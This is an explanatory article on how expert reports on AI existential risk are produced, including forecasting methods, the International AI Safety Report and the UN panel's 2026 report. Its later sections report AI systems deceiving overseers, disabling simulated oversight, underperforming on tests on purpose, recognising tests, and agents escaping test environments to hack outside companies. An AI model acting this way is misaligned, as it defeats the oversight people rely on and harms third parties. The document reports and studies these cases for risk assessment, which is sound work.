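# Expert reports on existential risk from AI: how they are produced and how much weight they carry

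## What an expert report on existential risk is, and how judgements become findings

An expert report on existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is a document in which academics or other specialists assess whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Such reports have appeared regularly since 2022. Governments sponsored some of them, and universities, think tanks and individual researchers produced others. Some, but not all, estimate the probability of disaster. None of the authors has observed such a disaster, so a reader who wants to judge a finding has to look at how they reached it.

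### Existential and catastrophic risk

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's future, such as lasting disempowerment. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes his definition, which covers both the early extinction of all intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent destruction of its potential. The second part matters for AI because it would include a world in which people survive but machines make every important decision forever. One way this could happen is loss of control, where AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it.

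Catastrophic risk means a risk of very large harm short of extinction, but each report sets its own threshold. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) gave their panel several examples of a catastrophe, including more than 1 million deaths and more than $100 billion in financial loss, an amount a single bad hurricane can cause. David Manheim set the threshold at 1 billion deaths when he questioned infectious-disease specialists about a global biological catastrophe. Because these events are so different, the probability of one is of little use in estimating the probability of the other.

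The point has a simple mathematical form, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives as

$$E[L] = P(E)\,E[L \mid E]$$

where $E$ is the event, $L$ is the loss (zero if the event does not happen), and the last term is the average loss if it does. Two reports can agree on $P(E)$ and still describe wildly different dangers, because they have put different things into $E$. A bare figure also needs a time horizon and some assumption about how people will deploy and restrain the technology.

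Insurers estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no human extinctions to count, and the worst global catastrophes have never happened either, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out. Even for events that do recur, a short record can mislead. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, imagine an asteroid strike with a true probability of 0.004 a year. A century of records would contain no strike about two times in three. Our records also exclude any past event that would have prevented our existence, however likely it was, an effect called the "anthropic shadow". Survivors could count catastrophes short of extinction, but AI has not yet caused one on a global scale, and nobody has built the systems that worry people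 most.

The probabilities in these reports are degrees of belief, which people revise as evidence comes in, rather than frequencies. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the sources they reviewed relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that there is no standard method for estimating "P(doom)", the popular name for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation.

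*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to work with contested probabilities drawn from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice. It gives the example of the engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, who also had no large statistical trials to rely on. The argument seems right, but it only shows that somebody must use rough figures, and any particular figure may still be a poor one.

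### Four kinds of document

A literature synthesis reviews published evidence and states what it supports, without polling its authors for probabilities. The main example is the International AI Safety Report, which first appeared in January 2025. A reader can trace each claim to a source, but where research is thin, the authors can do little more than say so.

A survey puts the same questions to many people, who answer once and separately. The largest in this field have been sent to thousands of AI researchers. Surveys show the spread of opinion but reveal little about the reasons for it. Pooling many answers cancels out individual errors only when people err independently. Beard and colleagues warn that members of a close-knit profession may share biases, in which case a larger sample would not remove them.

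Expert elicitation is any set procedure for collecting judgements, usually probabilities, from specialists and combining them. Surveys are the simplest form. Structured elicitation also gives participants feedback and a chance to revise their answers. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, participants answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. Saeri and colleagues chose this method partly because anonymity reduces the influence of status, and partly because some disagreement disappears once people find that they had read a definition differently. However, a participant may soften an unusual view to help the group converge.

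The other structured form is the forecasting tournament, which rewards people for the quality of their forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together domain experts and superforecasters. Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of a subject, such as AI or biosecurity, and superforecasters for their record of accurate short-range predictions, whatever their field. When two such groups disagree, organisers often look for a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute.

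The last kind is the argued report, in which an author or small team reasons from premises to a conclusion, sometimes giving each premise a probability. Critics can attack a single step, which is a great strength, but the final figure depends on the whole argument being sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this point about very small calculated risks, using estimates for the Large Hadron Collider as its test case. Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and the risk would be one in a thousand if it were. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. High estimates depend just as much on sound arguments, but a flaw can make them either too high or too low.

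### Signed statements

Two well-known documents from 2023 belong to the history of these reports but are easy to mistake for something else. One is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence whose signatories agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center, a non-profit, wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories on the day of release, 30 May. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not the leaders of Meta.

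The statement is good evidence that its signatories were willing to endorse it publicly, but not of how likely they thought extinction was, since someone who put the probability at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign. The list of signatures also leaves out everyone who read the statement and declined, so it can't show what share of readers agreed. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a stronger claim than the one about priority that the signatories had agreed to.

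The second document, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), makes an argument. Its 25 authors posted a draft in October 2023, and the journal Science published the final version on 20 May 2024. They reason that training signals capture a developer's intentions imperfectly, so even a careful company may build a system with goals nobody wanted. Such a system might win people's trust, get money and copy itself across servers. It might not need to do any of this, because competition could push companies and armies to hand over decisions anyway. They think this could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity", and they ask major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

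The article gives no probability and is best read as an argued report. It calls itself a "short consensus paper", but the consensus is among people who chose to write together, and it acknowledges that researchers in general do not agree on exactly how such risks arise.

### From a judgement to a probability

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes one careful procedure, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first researches the question alone, then gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, with reasons. The experts then see everyone's estimates without names and discuss the differences, including reasons why the opposite outcome might happen. Finally, each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the organisers combine these second estimates.

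A framing effect occurs when the wording of a question, rather than its content, changes people's answers. Different framings of the same AI milestone can shift researchers' estimated dates by ten to fifteen years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked.

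Many questions ask for a conditional probability, the probability of one event supposing that another happens. Multiplying along a chain gives the probability of the whole sequence:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

The arithmetic can look more objective than it is. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both were calculated by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape, yet they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

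A reader who multiplies published group medians can also end up with a figure that the typical participant would reject. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century, and then the chance of extinction if it does. The first says 90% and 1%, the second 10% and 90%, and the third 50% and 50%. Their overall probabilities are 0.9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%. But the median answer to each question is 50%, and multiplying those two medians gives 25%.

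### Combining the answers

An aggregation rule turns many individual answers into one figure. If five experts put the probability of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median (the middle answer) is 5% and the mean is about 17%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability $p$ to odds, $p/(1-p)$, multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. It gives about 4.4%.

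| Rule | Answers as given | Lowest answer drops to 0.001% | Highest answer rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 17.2% | 17.2% | 23.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.4% | 1.8% | 6.1% |

"Experts see a 17% risk" and "experts see a 5% risk" are therefore both accurate headlines about the same five people, and readers can tell why they differ only if they know which rule was used to combine the estimates. One person's estimate accounts for 12 of the mean's 17 percentage points. If the most confident optimist's estimate fell from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand, the mean would barely change, the geometric mean of odds would fall by more than half, and the median would stay the same.

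People still disagree about which rule is best. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean with a coherence argument. In its example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric rule assigns 32.5% to every event, so the total falls short of 100%, whereas the mean gives each a third. Commenters replied that medians and averages of log odds had beaten the mean on single yes-or-no questions with known answers. Hanea and colleagues compared many rules on three datasets and found most of them very similar in accuracy, though the majority outperformed the plain mean and median. All of this evidence comes from questions whose answers could eventually be checked. Forecasts of extinction can't be tested this way, and readers learn more from a report that prints the individual answers than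 from one that prints any single summary.

### Scoring forecasts, and the forecasts nobody can score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Over many forecasts, about four in five of the events that a calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance should happen. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures are averages of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

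The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives a bill an 80% chance of passing scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if it passes and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ if it fails. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some authors add the squared differences for both outcomes, which doubles every score, so a score should be reported with the formula used.

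Knowing a subject and forecasting it well are separate skills. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports that in many fields experience, qualifications and the esteem of colleagues do not predict good judgement under uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts. Many of those predictions were informal and vague, so this is only moderate evidence against today's specialists. Superforecasters have a better record, but Beard and colleagues note that their accuracy fell significantly on questions more than twelve months ahead. Neither group has shown skill at forecasting as far ahead as reports on existential risk need to look.

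Extinction forecasts can't supply the missing track record. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them. If it hasn't happened by 2100, a forecast of 5% will score 0.0025 and a forecast of 0.1% will score 0.000001. Both are excellent scores, and both will arrive too late for anyone to act on. A forecast of zero will score best whenever someone survives to do the scoring, however large the danger was.

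Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose two substitutes for scoring long-range forecasts against real outcomes. Organisers can score forecasts of early warning signs that will resolve within a few years. They can also split strong forecasters at random into two teams and ask each to predict the other's median answer, a method called reciprocal scoring, which gives feedback within days. Karger and colleagues rank reciprocal scoring below real outcomes and advise treating it warily. Two teams with the same blind spot would score well by predicting each other's mistake. Early warning signs avoid that problem, but Beard and colleagues saw no obvious way to tell how far success on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones.

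## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a literature synthesis written by scientists at the request of governments. It began at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 30 countries agreed to support a shared scientific account of the most advanced AI and its risks. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the work, which was first called "State of Science". Bengio writes on his website that the project was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments.

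### The editions

The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out a few days before a second summit, in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in time for a third summit, in Paris, and is nearly 300 pages long. Every edition covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots.

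The writers struggled to keep up with advances in AI. They finished the first full edition on 5 December 2024, and before it was published OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had beaten every earlier system on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note asking readers to remember, when reading the risk assessments, that AI had since become more capable. He also admitted that o3 had made a breakthrough on one test that he had thought out of reach until recently.

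In October 2025 Bengio and the two lead writers of the next edition, Clare and Prunkl, conceded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly report was too slow, and introduced shorter "Key Updates" to appear between editions. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), described systems that reason step by step and work alone for longer, and their implications for biological risks, cybersecurity and human oversight. A month later, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared shortly before a summit in New Delhi.

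| Document | Date | Summit | Experts involved | Countries nominating advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | Seoul | 75 | 30 |
| First edition | 29 January 2025 | Paris | 96 | 30 |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | none | | |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | none | | |
| Second edition | 3 February 2026 | New Delhi | over 100 | 29 |

The 2026 edition is narrower than the 2025 one. It covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio writes in his foreword that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other efforts, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which he co-chairs.

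### How the Chair and his colleagues produce it

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document, sets out the principles and procedures for producing the report. The Chair, Bengio, has the final say over the report's scope, writers and content, down to the wording. He appoints a writing group to draft the text and a group of senior advisers to guide the writers.

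Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each participating country nominates one member, as do the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. A secretariat at the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, collects the comments and coordinates the edits. The Chair and the secretariat then try to get the panel to agree. If they fail, the Chair decides, and any member who still disagrees after seeing a near-final version may have their objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

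The UK wrote these rules for the interim report and the first full edition, and planned to review them before any further reports. The 2026 edition describes much the same division of labour, except that outside specialists now check early drafts before the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups see the whole text.

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, so any of them can hold out for softer wording. No government can do that to the International AI Safety Report, and a government's absence can't stop publication, which became important in 2026. The drawback is that so much depends on Bengio, who is not a neutral figure. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and was the lead author of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*.

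The main protection against a slanted text, though an informal one, is the range of views among the report's named contributors. Sayash Kapoor, a writer on both full editions, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser on both, are prominent critics of inflated claims about AI. Both editions also had contributors who are much more worried about AI, including the senior advisers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. A chair who misrepresented the evidence would risk a public quarrel with some of these people.

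The report's rules let the writers cite work that has not passed peer review if it is of high quality, but do not define "high quality". Banning such work would have excluded much of the newest research. The writers put an asterisk next to any reference published by an AI company and any preprint with at least half its authors at AI companies. Asterisks are common in the passages on dangerous capabilities because the companies run many of the tests. In the 2025 edition, the writers warn that economic incentives may bias what companies find out about their own systems.

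The second rule forbids policy recommendations. The writers can describe the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in useless measures and waiting may leave society exposed, but they may not say which mistake would be worse, so readers must judge that for themselves. The rule probably makes it easier for governments with opposing policies to put their names to the report.

Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them to submit evidence for the next edition. Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 text, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and OpenAI joined the reviewers in 2026. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a web page about the first edition, says there was "no industry or government influence over the content", but its next sentence describes a review that included valuable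 input from industry leaders. The two statements are consistent only if "influence" means the power to decide the content.

The British government is also more involved in the report than the word "independent" might suggest. It owns the copyright and hosts the secretariat, which under the rules advises the Chair on whom to appoint as writers. The UK said it would keep hosting the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home. In 2026 it was still sharing the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio advises.

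### The objections on record

The interim report has a page headed "Differing views". Both entries on it come from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish member of the panel.

He first objected to the tone, which he found excessively negative. The text said that the future of AI was not predetermined, but he feared that its language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take less notice. In his second entry, he asked for future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democracy and the information people rely on, the regulations that might help, and human rights assessments done before anyone builds a system. He called the lack of these assessments a significant omission.

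No other panel member put an objection on that page, so the only complaint there about tone is that the report was too gloomy. Other members may have had objections they didn't record, since recording a dissent means disagreeing in public on behalf of a country. The contributors state in the same document that they disagree on several questions, "minor and major". The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no section of differing views, although the rules also allow dissent in footnotes.

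The 2026 edition partly met Seoighe's second request. It has a new section on human autonomy, which covers AI's effects on critical thinking and on how people form beliefs, but it leaves human rights, along with fairness and privacy, mainly to other assessments.

### Loss of control, edition by edition

The section on loss of control is the most relevant to existential risk. It takes up about ten pages of the 2025 edition and eight of the 2026 edition. Both editions report, in almost the same sentence, that some experts take seriously the possibility of humanity being marginalised or dying out, but the wording around that sentence has changed in ways that are easy to miss.

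| | Interim, May 2024 | First edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as loss of control | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even if they are clearly causing harm | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible |
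| What experts think of its likelihood | Implausible; likely; or unlikely but severe enough to consider | Implausible; likely; or of modest likelihood but severe enough to consider | Implausible; or likely enough to merit attention, given the severity |
| Systems of the time | No significant risk | No meaningful risk | Early signs of relevant capabilities, too weak to enable loss of control |

The first version described the middle group as seeing a "low-likelihood" risk, which the second changed to "modest-likelihood". The third version's summary of opinion no longer includes a group who simply thought loss of control likely. The stricter definition may explain part of this, since fewer people will expect an event that is harder to reverse. But none of these phrases is based on a count of researchers' views. The writers were summarising what researchers had argued in print, so readers can't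 tell whether opinion changed between versions or only the wording did.

The section also became narrower. The 2025 report distinguished active loss of control, where systems work against human oversight, from passive loss of control, where people hand over important decisions and stop checking them. The 2026 section leaves out the passive kind, and the chapter on human autonomy covers only part of it. Passive loss of control could still amount to an existential catastrophe, and the report now includes less about how it might happen.

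Another small change is in how the report describes the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. The Interim Report cited the statement and noted that it doesn't explicitly mention loss of control. The 2025 International AI Safety Report said that loss of control was among the concerns that had led people to sign. That is very likely true of many signatories, but the statement gives no reasons.

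### The evidence behind the wording

The 2025 International AI Safety Report considered both whether future AI systems will be able to undermine human control and whether any of them would. Some of the newest evidence on ability came from tests of OpenAI's o1 model. An outside research organisation commissioned by OpenAI reported that o1 had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", meaning achieving goals by evading human oversight. The report forecast that systems capable of causing loss of control were unlikely within several years unless AI progress was extremely rapid, in which case nobody could rule them out.

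The International AI Safety Report drew on incidents, experiments and theory to assess whether systems would use such abilities. An early chatbot had threatened to blackmail a philosophy professor. In one experiment, people with too little time rated an AI system's summaries of texts, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less true, some with invented quotations. In another, researchers rewarded a game-playing system for picking up a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot.

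The theory came from mathematical models of agents that pursue goals. Most goals are harder to achieve reliably while an overseer can interfere, so a capable system with almost any wrong goal would have a reason to escape oversight. The International AI Safety Report also explained why this argument is weaker than it seems. Some key models falsely assume that every possible way of generalising from the training data is equally likely. The models also depend on the idea of a system's "goals", which researchers can't yet observe directly in general-purpose AI.

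The 2026 discussion of misalignment, the tendency of a system to act against its developers' or users' intentions, relies mostly on experiments on language models and omits the mathematics. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", the models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored worse than usual on capability tests when the instructions said that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models also regularly recognised when they were being tested, which makes reassuring results harder to trust.

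These experiments show that today's methods can produce such behaviour, but they are poor evidence of how often it would arise in ordinary use, because researchers designed many of the situations to provoke it. The report acknowledges this and also includes less alarming results. Agents lost track of long tasks, and models trying to copy themselves could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting computing power.

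The 2026 edition also adds a third condition to ability and inclination: an environment that gives the system the chance to do harm. That chance depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. This improves on the 2025 account because it includes a part of the risk that whoever sets up the system can control.

None of the editions gives a probability of loss of control. The interim report gives the most direct explanation, which is that researchers have no agreed method for assessing it and that expert opinion can offer some guidance but can't replace research. The 2026 edition does include forecasts of AI capabilities, developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four OECD scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to acceleration. The writers evidently thought the evidence on loss of control was too thin for a forecast,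 and a number backed by an international panel would have looked more certain than it was. But without a number, one reader might take "modest likelihood" to mean 1% and another 20%, and they could want very different policies while both believing that they agree with the report.

The 2025 edition's conditional forecast may be more useful than a number would have been, because it shows readers what to watch. One measure of progress is the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The 2026 edition reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 the evaluator METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. By then, the best public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with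 a 50% success rate. The 2025 edition set no threshold for "extremely rapid", but these figures make the more worrying branch of its forecast hard to dismiss.

### The intrusions of 2026

*AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reported that in the summer of 2026 AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into outside companies (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and later disclosures revealed that the agents had communicated and collaborated beforehand. Members of the US Congress demanded urgent action.

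Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September, all during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

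These events have made part of the February text out of date. The report described the relevant behaviours as rudimentary, observed in specific laboratory settings, and usually ending in basic failure or detection. Seven months later, four leading developers had acknowledged intrusions into real systems. A subheading in the same section, "Long-term autonomous operation is not yet feasible", also looks outdated, although a model that finishes a 27-hour task half the time is still far from one that could run unaided for months.

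The central finding has held up better. By the 2026 definition, the intrusions were not loss of control, since regaining it was neither impossible nor, as far as the companies have disclosed, extremely costly. The intrusions also don't settle how likely the severe scenarios are. The third condition, the environment, looks well chosen in hindsight, because in Anthropic's cases a configuration mistake gave the models their opportunity. But the International AI Safety Report had mostly treated testing as a way for developers to discover dangerous behaviour before release, and here the harm happened during the tests themselves.

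Bengio's own language had become much stronger by the autumn. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September, he told the Council that AI agents had done things that "would be crimes if committed by a human", escaping containment, launching coordinated attacks and trying to evade detection. This description fits the reports about OpenAI's agents better than Anthropic's account of its own four incidents. The speech is a good guide to Bengio's views, and the difference in tone suggests that he had not simply written them into the February edition, which gives equal space to those who find loss of control implausible.

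### Reception

Much of the early attention went to disagreements among experts. Computer Weekly began its article on the interim report with their lack of agreement about the biggest risks. The UK government's press release presented the research as showing what AI could do if governments and society failed to deepen their collaboration on safety, which is close to the kind of recommendation the report's writers had to avoid.

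British and French ministers wrote a joint foreword to the 2025 edition, and Bengio's team presented it at the Paris summit that February. The United States and the UK refused to sign the summit's closing statement, and the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, concluded in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the meeting had revealed deep fractures instead of building consensus on safety. Axios (2025) recalled US Vice President JD Vance's remark in Paris that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", and predicted that the American approach to the New Delhi summit would send a major signal.

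In February 2026, the US declined to back the report's second edition. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, contributed a foreword, and the organisers showcased the report in New Delhi. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version. The Department of Commerce, whose official Saif Khan sat on the panel for the 2025 edition, did not answer a journalist's question about the decision. The US had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization weeks before, so the refusal may have had little to do with the report's contents.

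The US is the only country from the 2025 panel that is missing from the 2026 list, while China remains on it. The change is easy to overlook because the 2026 edition refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations". Bengio's announcement of that edition lists 29 nations, plus the UN, the OECD and the EU. The US absence weakens the claim that governments share a common scientific starting point, since the US has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers. It does not weaken the evidence in the report, and American academics still wrote and advised on much of it.

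A place on a summit programme is weak evidence of influence, but there is better evidence that people use the report. Experts advising California drew on it for their own study of frontier AI. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page it has since updated for the second edition, summarises the findings and names the Australians who took part. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which sets out an agenda for safety research, quotes the 2025 passage on loss of control as evidence that experts disagree. The passage is a fair summary of published arguments. Nobody polled experts for it, but each quotation makes "some consider it likely" sound more like a poll result.

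The most developed criticism by a researcher concerns the report's concept of safety. Roel Dobbe, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), praises the first edition as comprehensive but objects that its chapter on reducing risk deals mainly with technical fixes to AI models. He writes from the tradition of system safety, which treats safety as a property of a whole arrangement of people, organisations and machines. On that view, reliability is different from safety. A diagnostic model might be right 99% of the time and still be dangerous in a hospital that has dismissed the doctors who used to catch its mistakes. Dobbe also cites the report's own admission that tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world, which is what he would expect of methods that ignore context.

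The 2026 edition moves partway towards Dobbe's position. It lists him among its informal reviewers, gives a section to society's ability to absorb AI failures, and makes the deployment environment one of the three conditions for loss of control. Both sides could cite the intrusions of that summer in support of their views. A badly configured test let Anthropic's models out, which is the sort of organisational failure that Dobbe wants people to study. But the models also ignored signs that their targets were real, and correcting that is a technical problem.

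## The UN scientific panel's Preliminary Report of July 2026

The International AI Safety Report depends on one chair, Bengio, and a group of willing governments. The United Nations has since set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has a stronger claim to represent the whole world. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. On 1 July 2026 the panel published its first assessment, the Preliminary Report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The 58-page literature synthesis covers crop forecasting and AI companions as well as loss of control.

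### The mandate, the members and the money

The UN General Assembly established the panel through *Terms of reference and modalities*, usually called resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the resolution, 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. They must give governments one report a year, with shorter briefs in between when they see a need. The reports should be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it.

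The resolution also confines the panel to non-military AI. This leaves a gap in an assessment of existential risk, since *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* named competition between armies as one way AI could lead to disaster. The panel's members interpret the limit as also excluding chemical and biological misuse where it overlaps with the military domain.

An open call produced more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Governments could nominate people, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, then recommended a list of 40. The resolution barred UN employees and limited the list to two people of the same nationality or affiliation. His list covered 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany.

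The US forced a recorded vote on the list of panel members, which the General Assembly approved on 12 February 2026 with 117 votes in favour and only the US and Paraguay against (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The British delegate voted for the list but urged the new members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion, which the July report does not contain.

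The resolution also didn't give the panel its own budget. The UN has to support it from existing resources, and anyone else may contribute voluntarily as long as the contribution is made public. The report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy financed from the fortune of eBay's founder. It doesn't give the amounts.

### Four months, six weeks of writing

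The members first met on 3 March. Between then and 1 July they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. At the UN briefing that launched the report, Ressa said they had written it in about a month and a half, with figures through May.

The haste led to several errors. According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the economics chapter puts the figure at roughly 60%, counts from 1940, and applies it only to the United States. A cross-reference on evaluation points to the wrong section, and the bibliography lists the 2026 International AI Safety Report twice. None of these errors affects the findings on catastrophic harm, but they are the kind that outside reviewers catch, and the panel planned its wider consultation with external experts for after publication.

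### What the members agreed to

According to a disclaimer, the panel's text represents "a broad consensus among its members", and no member has to endorse every point. (The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous".) The disclaimer doesn't specify how many members make a consensus broad, or what happened to points they couldn't agree on.

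At the launch, Ressa described the rule differently, calling the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and the minimum that all 40 agreed on. She said that when so many people from different countries have to agree, they work towards a middle position, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

The two descriptions can't both be right. If every member accepted every sentence, the report would indeed be a floor. But under the printed rule, a sentence could go in even if several members objected that it was too alarming, and readers wouldn't know. In the International AI Safety Report, the Chair settles such disputes but panel members who dissent can have their objections printed, whereas the UN panel's report prints no objections.

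### Catastrophic harm and loss of control

The members write that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and the methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They don't say how much harm counts as catastrophic. As examples of what might follow, they list malicious uses ranging from fraud to biotechnology, so the word could mean a wave of scams or a pandemic. They give no probability and do not discuss extinction.

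The panel is more definite about loss of control. It says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents "grows significantly" as people give those agents more freedom to act. It bases its reasoning on two findings that the International AI Safety Report had also described: models increasingly recognise tests, and some have deceived people in experiments. A model that can do both could hide a dangerous ability during a test and use it later.

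The members also describe a possible feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, leaving people to control systems that might eventually outsmart them. On one set of AI research tasks, agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The members treat these results as a minimum because models had improved since the tests.

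The Preliminary Report's most concrete evidence is on cybersecurity. During a few weeks of testing in the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model and similar systems found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in widely used video software. Mozilla, which had been fixing 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser, fixed 423 in April 2026. AI can therefore find weaknesses that experts missed for decades, but how much damage an attacker could do with that ability depends on how quickly defenders use it to find and fix the flaws themselves.

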